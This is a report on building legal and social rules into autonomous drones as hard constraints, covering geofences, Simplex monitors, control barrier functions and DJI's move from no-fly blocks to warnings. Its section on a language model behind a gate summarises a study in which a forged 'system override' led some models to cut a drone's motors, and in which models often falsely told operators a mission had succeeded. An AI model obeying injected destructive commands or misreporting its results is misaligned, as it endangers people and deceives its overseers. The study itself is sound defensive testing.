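# Legal and social norms as hard constraints on autonomous drones

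## Drones, rules and hard constraints: the background

An autonomous drone is an uncrewed aircraft that steers itself for at least part of a flight. Dubot's *Integrating civil unmanned aircraft operating autonomously in non-segregated airspace* describes such an aircraft as one that must, at a given moment, manage its flight and make decisions without any human intervention. It may still have a radio link over which a person on the ground can send orders. The operator is the person or organisation legally responsible for the flight, whether or not anyone steers the aircraft. A bystander is a person near the flight who takes no part in it and has not agreed to it.

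Delivery drones now fly over many bystanders. According to Infostart's *Kiborultak a texasiak a kézbesítő drónok miatt, pokollá teszik az életüket* (2026), a Hungarian news report, Amazon wants to offer its Prime Air drone service in 500 American cities and towns by the end of 2026, and Walmart has passed one million drone deliveries. In Richardson, Texas, one man counted 52 drones over his house in one day. His neighbours ask what the cameras record over their houses and yards. Amazon says it keeps the images on encrypted drives that only authorised staff can open, and uses them only for safety and customer service. The Spokesman-Review's *Drones bring packages, plus noise and privacy concerns in Michigan* (2026) describes a similar argument around Detroit.

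Law and custom already forbid some of what these drones could do. Building a prohibition into a drone requires a statement precise enough for software and a mechanism that acts on it. Both depend on how the drone works.

### How a command reaches the motors

PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, has a typical control structure. A delivery starts as a list of waypoints, the places the drone should pass through in turn. The mission planner turns these into setpoints, which are the position, speed and heading the drone should have next, and sends them to the flight controller. *Experimental Implementation of an Adaptive Digital Autopilot* (2020) describes the controller as two nested loops. The outer loop compares the drone's intended and actual positions and computes the tilt and thrust needed to close the gap. The inner loop compares that tilt with the actual one and computes the turning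 force needed to correct it. A mixer then converts the thrust and turning force into a command for each motor.

An estimator combines readings from satellite positioning, accelerometers, a barometer and other sensors into one best guess of the drone's position and tilt. A stored map shows where obstacles and boundaries are. The camera may collect images for the customer, help with navigation, or do both.

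Many drones split flight control and autonomy between two computers. In *ROSflight 2.0* (2025), a research autopilot, a small flight control unit runs the fast control loops and a Linux "companion computer" runs most of the autonomy software. A safety pilot can still fly the aircraft if the companion computer fails. If a prohibition is implemented only on the companion computer, it is no longer enforced when that computer crashes. Implementing it on the flight control unit avoids this problem, but that unit has much less information about the scene below.

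### Where a prohibition can enter

A forbidden flight is easiest to stop before take-off. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* describes a development version that rejects a mission if any waypoint, or any leg between two waypoints, comes too close to a stored boundary. This version also refuses to arm the motors if the drone is already on the wrong side of the boundary, unless the operator has switched off the boundary's action.

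Route-planning software can leave forbidden paths out of its search. PX4 does this when a drone flies home, planning the return route around fenced areas. For a single "go to" command, it checks only the target, so a drone could accept a legal destination even if a forbidden zone lies in between. Planning limits can also cover emergencies. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (2026), a study of how a delivery drone should dodge other aircraft, confines every evasive manoeuvre to a tube around the planned route. The tube is a few tens of metres across, which leaves room to avoid a collision while keeping the drone clear of buildings and other drones' routes.

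The control loop is the last place where software can change the drone's motion, either by correcting a command before it reaches the motors or by taking over from the planner. PX4's possible reactions range from a warning message, through hovering, returning and landing, to shutting off all the controllers. According to its documentation, the basic boundary triggers a reaction only after the drone has crossed it.

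Software can enforce prohibitions on camera use without changing how the drone moves. It can stop recording over a given plot, blur faces before storage, or discard images after landing. Switching the camera off is harder because the drone may be using it to navigate. In that case, the software has to filter images before they are stored or transmitted. In PX4 systems with a companion computer, that computer is the natural place for the filter because traffic to the ground station and the cloud usually passes through it.

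### Four kinds of prohibition

*Forbidden places* are the most familiar kind of constraint. Stanford Law School's *Reining in the Drones*, a 2014 commentary with later additions, gives the example of a drone that cannot rise above 300 feet within five miles of any airport. The usual tool is a geofence, a boundary stored as coordinates. The drone's software must either keep the drone from crossing it or give a warning.

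A drone can make a dangerous manoeuvre even where it is permitted to fly. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (2026) treats each manoeuvre as a contract. Before a drone moves forward in response to a person's gesture, the system must have recognised the gesture with enough confidence, established the drone's position, and obtained recent data on the terrain and neighbouring drones. During the manoeuvre, the drone must stay above a minimum height from the ground, keep a minimum distance from other drones, and stay below a maximum speed. The manoeuvre ends either in an approved position or in a safe hover.

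*Forbidden observation or recording* concerns what the sensors collect. A drone may break such a rule even when it flies exactly where and how it should. *UAVs Meet Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, notes that drones on inspection or police work may unintentionally record identifiable people.

*Breaches of social expectation* include hovering close to a stranger or lingering outside a bedroom window with the camera off, even where no statute forbids them. *EgoNormia* (2025), a test of whether AI models understand everyday conduct, uses the term "physical social norms" for these shared expectations about how to behave around others in a common space. Its categories include politeness, privacy and proxemics (the distance people keep from one another).

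These kinds of rules overlap. A drone that hovers low over a garden party may be in a forbidden place, flying dangerously, filming people and breaking norms of courtesy, and each problem needs a different fix in the software.

### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint rules out an action, however much it would help the drone's mission. A soft constraint penalizes an action but still allows it.

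Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, put the distinction into one notation. Let x be the drone's state, u the command it receives and w a disturbance such as wind. Write each limit as a function c(x, u, w) whose value is zero or less as long as the drone respects the limit. For a minimum distance d to a person, c is d minus the actual distance. With d at 10 metres, a drone 12 metres away has c = −2 and a drone 7 metres away has c = +3. There are then three strengths of requirement:

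- hard: c ≤ 0 at every time step;
- probabilistic: Pr(c ≤ 0) ≥ p, where p is a chosen probability below one;
- soft: c ≤ ε, where ε is an overshoot of zero or more, and any overshoot above zero adds a penalty to the cost that the drone tries to minimise.

Suppose the planner measures penalties in seconds, and passing a pedestrian at 7 metres carries a penalty of 15. If the detour takes 10 seconds, the drone makes the detour. If it takes 20, the drone flies past the pedestrian, because the penalty is smaller than the delay. With a heavier penalty the drone accepts longer detours, but it will still fly past the pedestrian if the detour is long enough. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly observes that drones and robots that learn by trial and error can still take any action under soft constraints.

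*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation would be catastrophic, and soft constraints where the limit expresses a preference or the system can recover from a small overshoot. A hard constraint gives a stronger guarantee, but it needs an accurate model of the aircraft and often makes it fly more cautiously than necessary. At least one permitted action must also exist at every moment. If a drone must leave a zone because a helicopter is coming, and the only way out passes too close to a pedestrian, two hard constraints together forbid every action. As a compromise for such cases, the review describes a constraint that is hard while some action can satisfy it and becomes soft when none can.

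Legal rules are not hard constraints in this sense. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, separates physical constraints, which nothing can violate, from norms, which an agent can violate at the risk of a sanction. A driver cannot pass through a concrete barrier but can run a red light after weighing the gain against the fine. Turning a legal rule into a hard constraint removes that choice and makes the rule more binding than it ever was on people. This is the attraction, but it is also a difficulty, because the law sometimes relies on the choice. Dubot points out that under the Rules of the Air, the traffic code of aviation, a pilot may depart from the rules in the interest of safety. A drone that treats every rule as a hard constraint can do this only if someone has written the exception into its constraints.

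### Specification, enforcement and a first formula

A specification states precisely what the drone must or must not do, so that someone can check its behaviour. Enforcement is the mechanism that makes the drone meet the specification during flight. Either can fail on its own. A good specification has no effect if no part of the drone acts on it, and enforcing a flawed one reliably makes the drone fly wrongly.

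*Complex Autonomous UAV Task Execution and Decision-Making With s(CASP)* (Kimbrell, Tudor and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone, tested only in simulation, that picks each action from those its logic program classes as legal. For instance, it will not spray a garden bed while people are too close. An example rule in the paper defines a location as unsafe with two conditions, "on fire" and "no-fly zone", separated by a comma, which means "and" in this language. As printed, the rule bars only places that are both burning and inside a no-fly zone, so a drone that enforced it perfectly could still enter a no-fly zone that was not on fire. The rule was surely meant to use "or".

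Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about time, and it suits prohibitions well because most of them have the form "never" or "not until". Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, write the requirement to avoid collisions in a version of it called signal temporal logic, which handles continuous time and measured quantities. With a person in place of their obstacle, it reads:

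□[0,∞) dist(drone, person) ≥ d

The square □ means "always", and [0,∞) is the period over which it applies, from now (0) without end (∞). The term dist(drone, person) is the distance between the two at a given moment, ≥ means "at least", and d is a fixed number of metres. The formula means that at every moment from now on, the drone is at least d metres from the person.

A few more symbols cover most of what a drone needs. The diamond ◇ means "eventually", ∧ means "and", → means "if … then", and U means "until". "Outside U Cleared" keeps the drone outside a zone until it has clearance. "□(Helicopter → ◇[0,30] Away)" requires that whenever a helicopter appears, the drone is away within 30 seconds. A delivery combines both sorts of statement:

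◇[0,T] Delivered ∧ □[0,T] Safe

A delivery drone must deliver its parcel within time T and stay safe throughout. Computer scientists call the first requirement, that something eventually happens, a liveness property, and the second, that something always holds, a safety property. Both are necessary because a drone that never left the depot would satisfy every prohibition but deliver nothing.

The short formula about distance covers only one person, so the drone needs a copy for each person it might meet. It does not specify whether a resident behind a window counts as a person. It also refers to the true distance, but the drone has only an estimate.

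### The running example: a parcel drone on a suburban street

One example will illustrate all the views. A drone leaves a distribution centre with a parcel for a house five kilometres away. Nobody on the ground can see it for most of the trip, so the flight is beyond the operator's visual line of sight (BVLOS). It cruises at about 60 metres, or 200 feet, the height Richardson residents say they were originally promised. The direct route to the customer passes through the edge of the protected zone around a hospital helipad, and over a row of fenced gardens and a school playground at break time. A downward-facing camera helps the drone navigate and find a clear spot for the parcel. A stranger is walking a dog on the pavement outside the customer's house.

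The rules below apply to the flight. Their numbers are illustrative and don't come from any statute. A rule is crisp if two people with the same complete record of the flight would have to agree on whether the drone broke it.

| Rule | Kind | Crisp or vague |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at least 500 m from the helipad | Place | Crisp |
| Stay below 120 m | Place | Crisp |
| Stay inside the tube around the planned route | Manoeuvre | Crisp |
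| Keep at least 10 m from any bystander | Manoeuvre | Crisp, if the drone detects the bystander |
| Do not endanger people or property | Manoeuvre | Vague |
| Store no images taken over the playground | Observation | Crisp |
| Record no more of the gardens than the flight needs | Observation | Vague |
| Do not hover close to the stranger for longer than necessary | Social | Vague |
| Do not make a nuisance of the route | Social | Vague |

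The precise rules mostly concern positions and the vague ones mostly concern people, but the division is not strict. The bystander rule is precisely worded, but a drone can follow it only as well as it can detect bystanders. The ban on endangering people, which Dubot takes directly from the Rules of the Air, is vague even though it is as old and as serious as any rule in aviation.

An engineer can always replace a vague rule with a precise one that software can check, such as "never hover below 30 metres over a garden for more than five seconds". But this rule would allow a drone to hover over the garden at 31 metres all afternoon.

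Another problem with the nuisance rule is that no single flight breaks it. TechRadar's *'It is driving me crazy'* quotes Amazon's statement that people on the ground typically hear a drone for about 30 seconds. At that rate, the 52 drones over one Richardson house make 26 minutes of noise a day. A formula about one flight cannot express the complaint, so the specification would have to cover the whole fleet.

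### Four views of what to do with the rules

Stanford Law School's commentary proposes that drones themselves block forbidden behaviour by downloading the local rules and following them, deliberately bypassing the user.

Another view is that the drone should warn the operator, as PX4 does when its boundary action is set to "Warning", and that the operator should be legally responsible for what happens next.

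A third paper, *Probabilistic Mission Design for Neuro-Symbolic Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025), maps the probability that a drone will satisfy the rules at each point, given uncertain map data and sensors. An operator can grant or refuse clearance based on these probabilities.

The last ranks the rules so that the more serious one prevails. In Dubot's draft code, for example, avoiding injury to people comes before obeying orders, which comes before protecting property.

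One drone can combine these views. It might block entry to the helipad zone, warn about the gardens and rank the stranger's safety above the parcel. Advocates of the different views disagree on four questions. The first is whether anyone can write the law precisely enough for a machine. If a "do not endanger" rule is too hard to formalise, blocking can enforce only the easier rules. The second is whether anyone can measure privacy and good manners, which the parcel drone can violate without leaving its permitted route. The third is whether built-in limits hold in real flight, where sensors can be faulty and owners may want the limits removed. The fourth is who should set the limits. *Mission Design for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles using Hybrid Probabilistic Logic Programs* (2024) lets a public body write the rules for public space and the operator add only stricter ones, so the people in the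 fenced gardens have no say of their own.

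## The case for blocking forbidden flight in the aircraft itself

A limit built into the aircraft blocks forbidden flight even when the operator would not prevent it. The operator may not know that a hospital has a protected zone, may be looking at another screen when the drone drifts towards it, or may decide that a shortcut through it is worth the risk.

The most vivid evidence comes from crewed aviation. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity in May 2016. His aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit voice warned "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up", and his instructor shouted over the radio three times, but he was unconscious and could not respond. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System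 (Auto GCAS), which the jets had carried for less than two years, then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

A separate component that only enforces the limit is also easier to verify than the planner, because it is much smaller and engineers can check it on its own. Commercial aviation treats a failure as "extremely improbable" only at a rate of about one per billion flight hours. A single aircraft would take some 114,000 years to fly that many hours, so testing alone cannot establish such a rate for a drone whose planner contains a neural network. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the separate component does not get harder as the planner gets more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat the work when the planner changes. They don't regard the component as a substitute for having some confidence in the planner.

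Stanford Law School's commentary takes the idea furthest, from a few fixed limits to local law in general. Before take-off, its imagined drone would log in to a shared database of transport rules, check that its copy is current for the area, and download any changes. It would accept orders only after this step, and would ignore any that the rules forbid. Stadiums and film sets could run "beacons" that signal drones to stay away, much as websites use robots.txt files to ask web crawlers to stay out. The commentary argues that hardly any operator would read all these rules in a manual. It even calls the operator's ignorance a blessing, because someone who cannot change the drone's settings has a defence against liability for them.

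The proposal explains why built-in limits would be convenient better than it explains how they would work. Its examples, stadiums and a height limit near an airport, are easy cases, and web crawlers can ignore robots.txt. The commentary also acknowledges that such drones could be easier to hack because, since 2016, an exemption in American copyright law has allowed people to bypass the software locks on vehicles for "lawful modification". It doesn't explain how a drone would ignore an order. Control engineers have worked on that problem in detail, at least for movement, but limits on filming need different tools.

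### From a polygon to a margin

DJI, the best-known maker of consumer drones, built geofences into its products for years. A geofence usually begins as a list of corners, each with a latitude and a longitude, plus a lowest and a highest permitted altitude. The software converts the corners into metres east and north of a local point and joins them into a polygon. To check whether the drone is inside, it draws a line outwards from the drone in any direction and counts the edges it crosses. The drone is inside if the count is odd.

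Even this step involves choices. The protected zone around the helipad in the running example is a circle with a radius of 500 metres, which a polygon can only approximate. If a designer puts the corners of a 12-sided polygon on the circle, the middle of each side lies 17 metres inside it, and the area between the side and the circle is unprotected. Drawing the polygon around the outside of the circle protects the whole zone, but the corners are then about 518 metres from the centre, and some legal airspace is forbidden.

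The software also needs more than a yes or no about the drone's present position. It therefore computes the distance to the nearest edge, which engineers usually write as h. This margin is positive on the permitted side, zero at the fence and negative beyond it. (The sign is the opposite of the limit function c in the previous section.)

A drone with a positive margin may still be unable to stop before the fence. Suppose a drone is 10 metres from the fence, flying straight at it at 12 metres per second, and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. It needs 12² / (2 × 4) = 18 metres to stop, so although it has broken no rule yet, it will cross the fence even if it brakes immediately. Hobbs and colleagues call the states that currently respect the limit the constraint set, and the smaller group from which the drone can go on respecting it the safe set. Enforcement means keeping the drone in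 the safe set. For a drone heading straight at a fence at speed v, with maximum deceleration a, that set contains every position at least v²/(2a) from the fence.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture does this with a switch between two controllers. It has four parts:

- an unverified primary controller, which flies the mission and may be a neural network, a complicated planner or a human pilot;
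- a monitor, which checks whether the primary controller's command would lead out of the safe set;
- a verified fallback controller, which can do very little but does it reliably, such as braking and hovering;
- a switch, which sends one controller's commands to the motors.

In one common version, the monitor takes each command the primary controller proposes, computes where the drone would be one step later, and simulates the fallback from there. If the simulated drone comes to rest on the permitted side of the fence, the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise the switch discards it and engages the fallback. The drone starts in a state from which the fallback works, and the monitor accepts only commands that lead to another such state, so the fallback is always available.

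The fallback must end in something the aircraft can keep doing safely. A quadcopter can hover, at least until its battery runs low. A fixed-wing aircraft must keep moving to stay in the air, so its fallback might be to circle entirely inside the fence.

When the parcel drone flies straight towards the edge of the helipad zone at 12 metres per second, it needs 18 metres to brake. If half a second passes between detecting the danger and starting to brake, it covers another 6 metres. If its position estimate can be wrong by 3 metres, it needs 3 more. The monitor must therefore switch to the fallback when the estimated distance to the edge reaches 27 metres.

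If the monitor returns control as soon as the drone has stopped and the danger has passed, a primary controller that is still heading for the zone will push forward again, and the drone will repeatedly lurch and brake. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this "chatter" can wear out parts. The alternative is a latch, which keeps the fallback engaged until another condition is met, such as a person having looked at the problem.

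Auto GCAS is a Simplex system with a human pilot as its primary controller, and its design complicates the case for blocking. Its engineers put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of "prevent collisions" in their requirements. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. The designers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it started with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. One pilot thought a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that being able to turn it off helped win pilots' trust.

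The system that saved the unconscious student depends on goodwill, because a pilot has to leave it switched on. A parcel company whose drones kept stopping needlessly would be tempted to switch such a system off. False alarms matter more on Stanford's drone, which has no such switch, because the operator would have no lawful way to escape them.

The standards organisation ASTM International includes Simplex in F3269, its first standard on runtime assurance for uncrewed aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design with several fallbacks side by side. One might avoid other aircraft, another the ground and another no-fly zones. A second edition also allows designs that filter commands instead of switching controllers. Hobbs and colleagues see the standard as a near-term route to certification for controllers that engineers cannot verify by the usual methods.

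More recent work extends the architecture to large AI models. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that such models should help a drone interpret its surroundings and plan, but not control it directly. Their design has a Simplex layer at the bottom, with a monitor and a verified safe controller that takes over when the learned controller breaks a constraint. The paper is a research agenda, and much of it concerns how to give the monitor trustworthy information.

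### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch either passes a command or throws it away. A control barrier function makes a smaller correction. It uses the margin h and requires, at every moment, that

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The drone may approach the fence, but the permitted rate of approach shrinks as it gets closer. At the fence, h is zero, so the margin may not shrink at all. If the condition holds throughout, the margin after t seconds is at least its starting value multiplied by e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

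For a drone flying straight at a fence at speed v, dh/dt is −v, so the condition becomes v ≤ αh. With α at 0.3 per second, the speed limit is 0.3 times the distance. At 60 metres the limit is 18 metres per second, which doesn't affect a drone flying at 12. The filter starts to act at 40 metres, where the limit is 12, and at 20 metres it allows only 6.

| Estimated distance to the fence | Speed under the switching monitor | Speed under the barrier filter |
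|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 12 m/s | 12 m/s |
| 30 m | 12 m/s | 9 m/s |
| 20 m | 11.7 m/s | 6 m/s |
| 10 m | 7.5 m/s | 3 m/s |
| 3 m | 0 m/s | 0.9 m/s |

The filter's 40 metres excludes the half-second delay and the position error. Adding the same 9 metres for those would make it start at 49 metres, compared with 27 for the switch. Starting earlier makes the intervention gentler but slows flight near the fence.

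A larger α would let the drone start slowing closer to the boundary, but its braking power restricts how large α can be. A drone that follows the limit exactly has to decelerate at α times its speed. At 12 metres per second with α at 0.3, that is 3.6 metres per second squared, just within the 4 available. With α at 0.5, braking would start 24 metres from the boundary and require 6 metres per second squared. This drone cannot brake that hard, so the formula's guarantee would no longer hold.

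When the drone is not flying straight at the fence, the software looks for the permitted command closest to the one that the planner asked for:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

The planner's desired command is u_des, the command that reaches the drone is u, and the double bars measure the size of the difference between them. Suppose the fence is 20 metres to the north and the planner commands 8 metres per second north and 9 east. The filter reduces the northward speed to 6 and leaves the eastward speed at 9. The drone approaches the fence more slowly but keeps its full speed along it, whereas a braking fallback would have stopped it. This matters on the suburban street, where the drone may have forbidden gardens on both sides and a legal path between them.

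So far the example has assumed that the software commands speed directly. Often it commands acceleration, and then distance alone no longer works as the margin. Braking changes how fast the drone is moving, but it does not change the distance at that same instant, so the command does not appear in dh/dt and the filter has nothing to adjust. One remedy is to build the speed into the margin. For a drone that can brake at 4 metres per second squared, let h be d − v²/8, where d is the distance to the fence. This is the distance that would be left over after full braking. If a is the acceleration towards the fence, then

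dh/dt = −v(1 + a/4)

When h reaches zero, the condition requires a to be −4 or lower, which means full braking. Full braking always satisfies the condition because it keeps h constant, so every state in the safe set has at least one permitted command. Hobbs and colleagues derive the equivalent result for a spacecraft approaching an object.

Fixed-wing aircraft are harder because they cannot stop and must roll to turn. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, built a filter to keep an aircraft behind a geofence while it avoided other aircraft. To their knowledge, nobody had used control barrier functions for both tasks at once on a fixed-wing aircraft. Their model describes the aircraft by its position, orientation and speed, and its controls are acceleration, roll rate and pitch rate. They combined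 the distances to the other aircraft and to the fence boundaries into a single margin, and compared three ways of turning it into a usable barrier function. A poor choice may leave some controls unused, so that the aircraft has to avoid a collision without, say, rolling into a turn.

The filter performed both tasks in simulation, on the simple model and on a more detailed one. But the mathematical guarantee assumes that the aircraft can accelerate and turn as hard as the filter commands. Molnar and colleagues say that capping excessive commands, or relaxing the safety condition to allow for physical limits, loses the formal guarantee. They tuned their controllers to keep the commands reasonable in the simulations, and left more advanced methods that handle such limits properly for later work.

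### A language model behind a gate

The argument for separate verification is strongest when nobody can vouch for the primary controller. Ramos Silva and Burke tested such a case in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026). A large language model receives a request in plain English and flies the mission by issuing high-level commands, such as "take off" or "go to this location", while the drone's own autopilot keeps it stable. A program called DroneServer sits between the model and the autopilot and treats the model as an "untrusted commander".

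The server offers the model 98 tools, or types of command, and puts every call through a fixed series of checks. These cover the sender's permissions, how dangerous the command is, whether altitude and speed are within bounds, and whether the target lies inside a geofence. If a check crashes, the server blocks the command. The server keeps its own fence because the autopilot's fence may be switched off or missing without warning. The checks take a median of 0.12 milliseconds, a tiny fraction of the time the model spends on a decision.

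Ramos Silva and Burke ran 1,070 trials and scored 1,037, of which 914 succeeded. All but 27 of the scored trials took place in simulation. To test the fence, they asked eleven model configurations to fly a drone to a point 50 kilometres due north, five times on each of two autopilots. The model declined in 48 of these 110 trials. In the other 62, it sent the command, the server rejected it every time, and no drone left the permitted zone.

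This is good evidence that a model's arguments cannot override a check on coordinates, but much weaker evidence about flight near a fence. The order was the same in all 110 trials and would have sent the drone far outside the boundary, so the server could refuse it without calculating a braking distance or allowing for position error.

In another test, the model received a forged "system override" with instructions to cut the motors, climb to 5,000 metres and erase the flight logs. The server's altitude limit stopped the climb every time, but the server had no absolute ban on cutting the motors. It responded to that command with a description of the consequences and a one-time code, and the model had to repeat the command with the code. Grok 4.20 completed this procedure and cut the simulated drone's motors in all ten trials with its reasoning mode turned off, but refused every time with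 reasoning turned on. In 13 of the whole study's 123 failures, a model carried out an injected destructive command.

In this report's terms, the altitude bound and the fence were hard constraints, but the confirmation step was not, because any commander could still cut the motors by asking twice. Ramos Silva and Burke reach a similar conclusion and propose a second confirmation through a channel that the model cannot write to, but they have not built it.

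Most of the failures did not involve forbidden flight. In the largest group, 20 trials, a model sent the next command without checking that the drone had arrived. In another 16, a bug in the server's mission software left parts of the route unflown. In 62 of the 123 failures, the model reported to the operator that the mission had succeeded, often by repeating a false message from the server.

The real flights used three small quadcopters inside netted cages, with a safety pilot ready to take over by radio. Of the 27 scored trials, 25 succeeded, and in the other two the model aborted the mission. In one demonstration, the server rejected a target 30 metres outside the fence while the drone was in the air, and the drone held position and then landed normally. Ramos Silva and Burke also ran 29 attacks against the server in simulation, and it handled all of them as intended. They wrote the attacks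 themselves and caution that the result shows only how the server handles attacks they could think of.

Another reservation is that DroneServer runs on a cloud computer, not in the aircraft, and checks only the commands that pass through it. The safety pilot's radio bypasses it, as it must in an emergency, but anyone else's direct link to the autopilot would bypass it too.

### What the guarantees assume

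The proofs for Simplex and barrier filters show that a drone will respect its limits provided that the model of the drone is right, its position is known to within a stated error, and the limits can all be met at once.

The guarantee depends first on an accurate model of the drone. The switching distance of 27 metres assumed braking at 4 metres per second squared. If a heavy parcel or a tailwind reduces that to 3, braking alone takes 24 metres and the total rises to 33. A monitor that still switches at 27 metres can let the drone cross the line by up to 6 metres. Designers can guard against this by setting a bound on the disturbance and requiring the barrier condition to hold for the worst case within it. This requires a wider margin, and the guarantee no longer holds if the wind exceeds the bound.

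Errors in measuring position are subtler. Ramos Silva and Burke found that their code had five times turned "20 metres above home" into a command to fly underground, because parts of it measured altitude from different reference points. On one of their real drones, nearby electronics had warmed the barometer by about 10 °C. When the propellers cooled it at take-off, it registered a false climb of 0.5 to 0.9 metres per degree. The autopilot descended to compensate, while every altitude display stayed steady. A monitor that shares the autopilot's altitude estimate would have computed its margin from the same wrong number. Such an error can easily exceed the 3 metres allowed in the braking example.

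Bad data can turn a safety system into a hazard. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a navigation fault that leads Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. The system therefore does not intervene when something it depends on has failed. That is sensible when a pilot on board can still fly the aircraft. On a drone with nobody steering, the limit stops applying when the drone's position is least certain, so the designer needs some other response, such as landing.

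Limits that concern people also depend on how well the drone can detect people. Zheng and colleagues want perception software to report "unknown" when it cannot identify an object, along with a measure of its uncertainty, instead of passing on its best guess as fact. The monitor could then keep the drone away from anything that might be a person, though the drone would also stop more often for objects such as garden furniture.

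### When two limits leave no permitted command

A barrier filter can leave a drone with no permitted action, like the drone caught between a helicopter and a pedestrian in the previous section. Suppose the parcel drone hovers 10 metres south of a fence, with α again at 0.3. The fence limits its northward speed to 3 metres per second. Another drone approaches from due south at 8 metres per second. It is 20 metres away and the required separation is 10 metres, which leaves a margin of 10 metres. The filter lets that margin shrink by at most 3 metres per second, so the parcel drone must fly north at 5 metres per second or faster. The fence allows at most 3, so the optimisation has no solution.

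A human pilot would probably climb or move sideways. The filter cannot find that escape, because at the instant it calculates, a move upwards or sideways changes neither distance. Molnar and colleagues note that most controllers of this type respond only to the current state. A planner that simulated the next few seconds could find the escape.

When such conflicts leave the filter with no solution, it can hand over to a fallback controller, as Hobbs and colleagues recommend. In this example, a fallback that hovers would keep the drone from crossing the fence, but the other drone would keep getting closer. The software can also soften one of the limits, which makes a solution possible again but no longer guarantees that the drone will stay within that limit.

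Another approach is to keep a separate monitor for each limit and have the switch respond to the most critical danger first, as a pilot would. Engineers can then verify and replace each monitor separately, but the drone may cross a geofence while avoiding the ground. Hobbs and colleagues observe that whether this is acceptable depends on the situation. It probably is if the geofence marks the edge of an empty field, but if it protects the approach to a helipad, the drone may avoid the ground and hit a helicopter instead.

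The more thorough solution is to design the limits together. The Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System, a successor to Auto GCAS, considers the ground and other aircraft at the same time, and rejects any manoeuvre that would avoid one by hitting the other. A drone could include its geofence too and look for a manoeuvre that satisfies every limit. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the integrated approach gives better answers but adds greatly to cost and development time. Sometimes no manoeuvre satisfies every limit, so the designer must decide before the flight which one the drone will break.

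## The case for warning the operator and holding the operator responsible

When two limits conflict, a manufacturer that has built in a block has already decided, for every customer, which one takes priority. Supporters of warnings would leave that decision to the operator, who knows why the drone is flying and is legally responsible for the flight.

DJI blocked flights near airports for more than ten years, then replaced nearly all the blocks with warnings in 2024 and 2025.

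### How DJI's no-fly zones worked

DJI introduced no-fly zones in 2013, on its own initiative. In January 2015, one of its Phantom drones crashed on the White House grounds. The company then announced an update. According to AVweb's *Drones Programmed to Avoid Airports and the White House*, the update would keep DJI drones from taking off within 15.5 miles of central Washington and make any drone that strayed into that area land. Fortune (2015) reported that the update also covered more than 10,000 airports, and that most owners could decline it but would then miss later features.

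A fuller system called GEO followed that November. Leswing (2015), in *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore*, reports that GEO by default kept drones from entering or taking off in forbidden zones. It also added temporary restrictions, such as over forest fires. Users with a legitimate reason to fly could unlock some zones themselves after registering a phone number and a credit card.

The zones differed in strength. heliguy's *DJI Removes Majority Of Its Drone Geofencing Restrictions*, from a British drone dealer, describes five types:

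| Zone | Effect on the drone | What the pilot needed to fly there |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted (red) | No flight | A licence from DJI |
| Authorisation (blue) | Limited flight by default | A verified DJI account |
| Altitude (grey) | Warning or height limit | Nothing, below the limit |
| Enhanced Warning (orange) | Prompt before flight | Confirmation on the screen |
| Warning (yellow) | Message | Nothing |

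To unlock a red zone, the pilot sent DJI proof of permission, and an employee reviewed the application. The pilot then loaded the licence into the flight app. According to heliguy's *How to unlock GEO zones on your DJI Drone*, the licence can last up to one year for individuals and three years for verified users.

DJI has never liked to call GEO, its geofencing system, enforcement. DroneLife (2016) noted that the company described GEO as "advisory only", although DJI said in the same description that red zones prevented flight. In 2025 DJI again insisted that GEO had always been an educational tool. That is difficult to accept for the red zones, which were a hard constraint on pilots without a licence, even though DJI could lift the constraint and a determined pilot could get round it.

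### From blocks to warnings

In January 2024 DJI began replacing its own zones with official maps in the United Kingdom and nine other European countries, including Germany and France (DJI, 2024). Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June. DJI made the change in the United States on 13 January 2025 and said the remaining EU countries would get the update the same month (DJI, 2025). The former red zones became Enhanced Warning Zones, drawn from the aviation authorities' data.

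A pilot can fly in an Enhanced Warning Zone after ticking a box on the screen, without a verified account or an internet connection. Like the confirmation code in Ramos Silva and Burke's server, the box delays the action but does not prevent it.

DJI kept no mandatory no-fly zones in the United States. In written answers printed in The Verge's *DJI will no longer stop drones from flying over airports*, the company confirmed that the change covered every American location and replied "Not applicable" when asked which places it still blocked.

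The British position is less clear, but the 2024 update probably removed the mandatory zones around airports, at least for drones with updated software. Heliguy's maps of Gatwick and Manchester after the update show Enhanced Warning Zones and no remaining red zones. These maps are better evidence than The Verge's statement that the update had "reportedly" kept mandatory zones around UK airports. Users in a forum thread, *DJI Mini 4 Pro not able to fly despite NOT being in an FRZ*, mention two blocks over royal residences that soon turned back into warnings, and one user had suspected a bug. Some older models still needed an unlocking request, but DJI no longer asked their owners for proof of permission.

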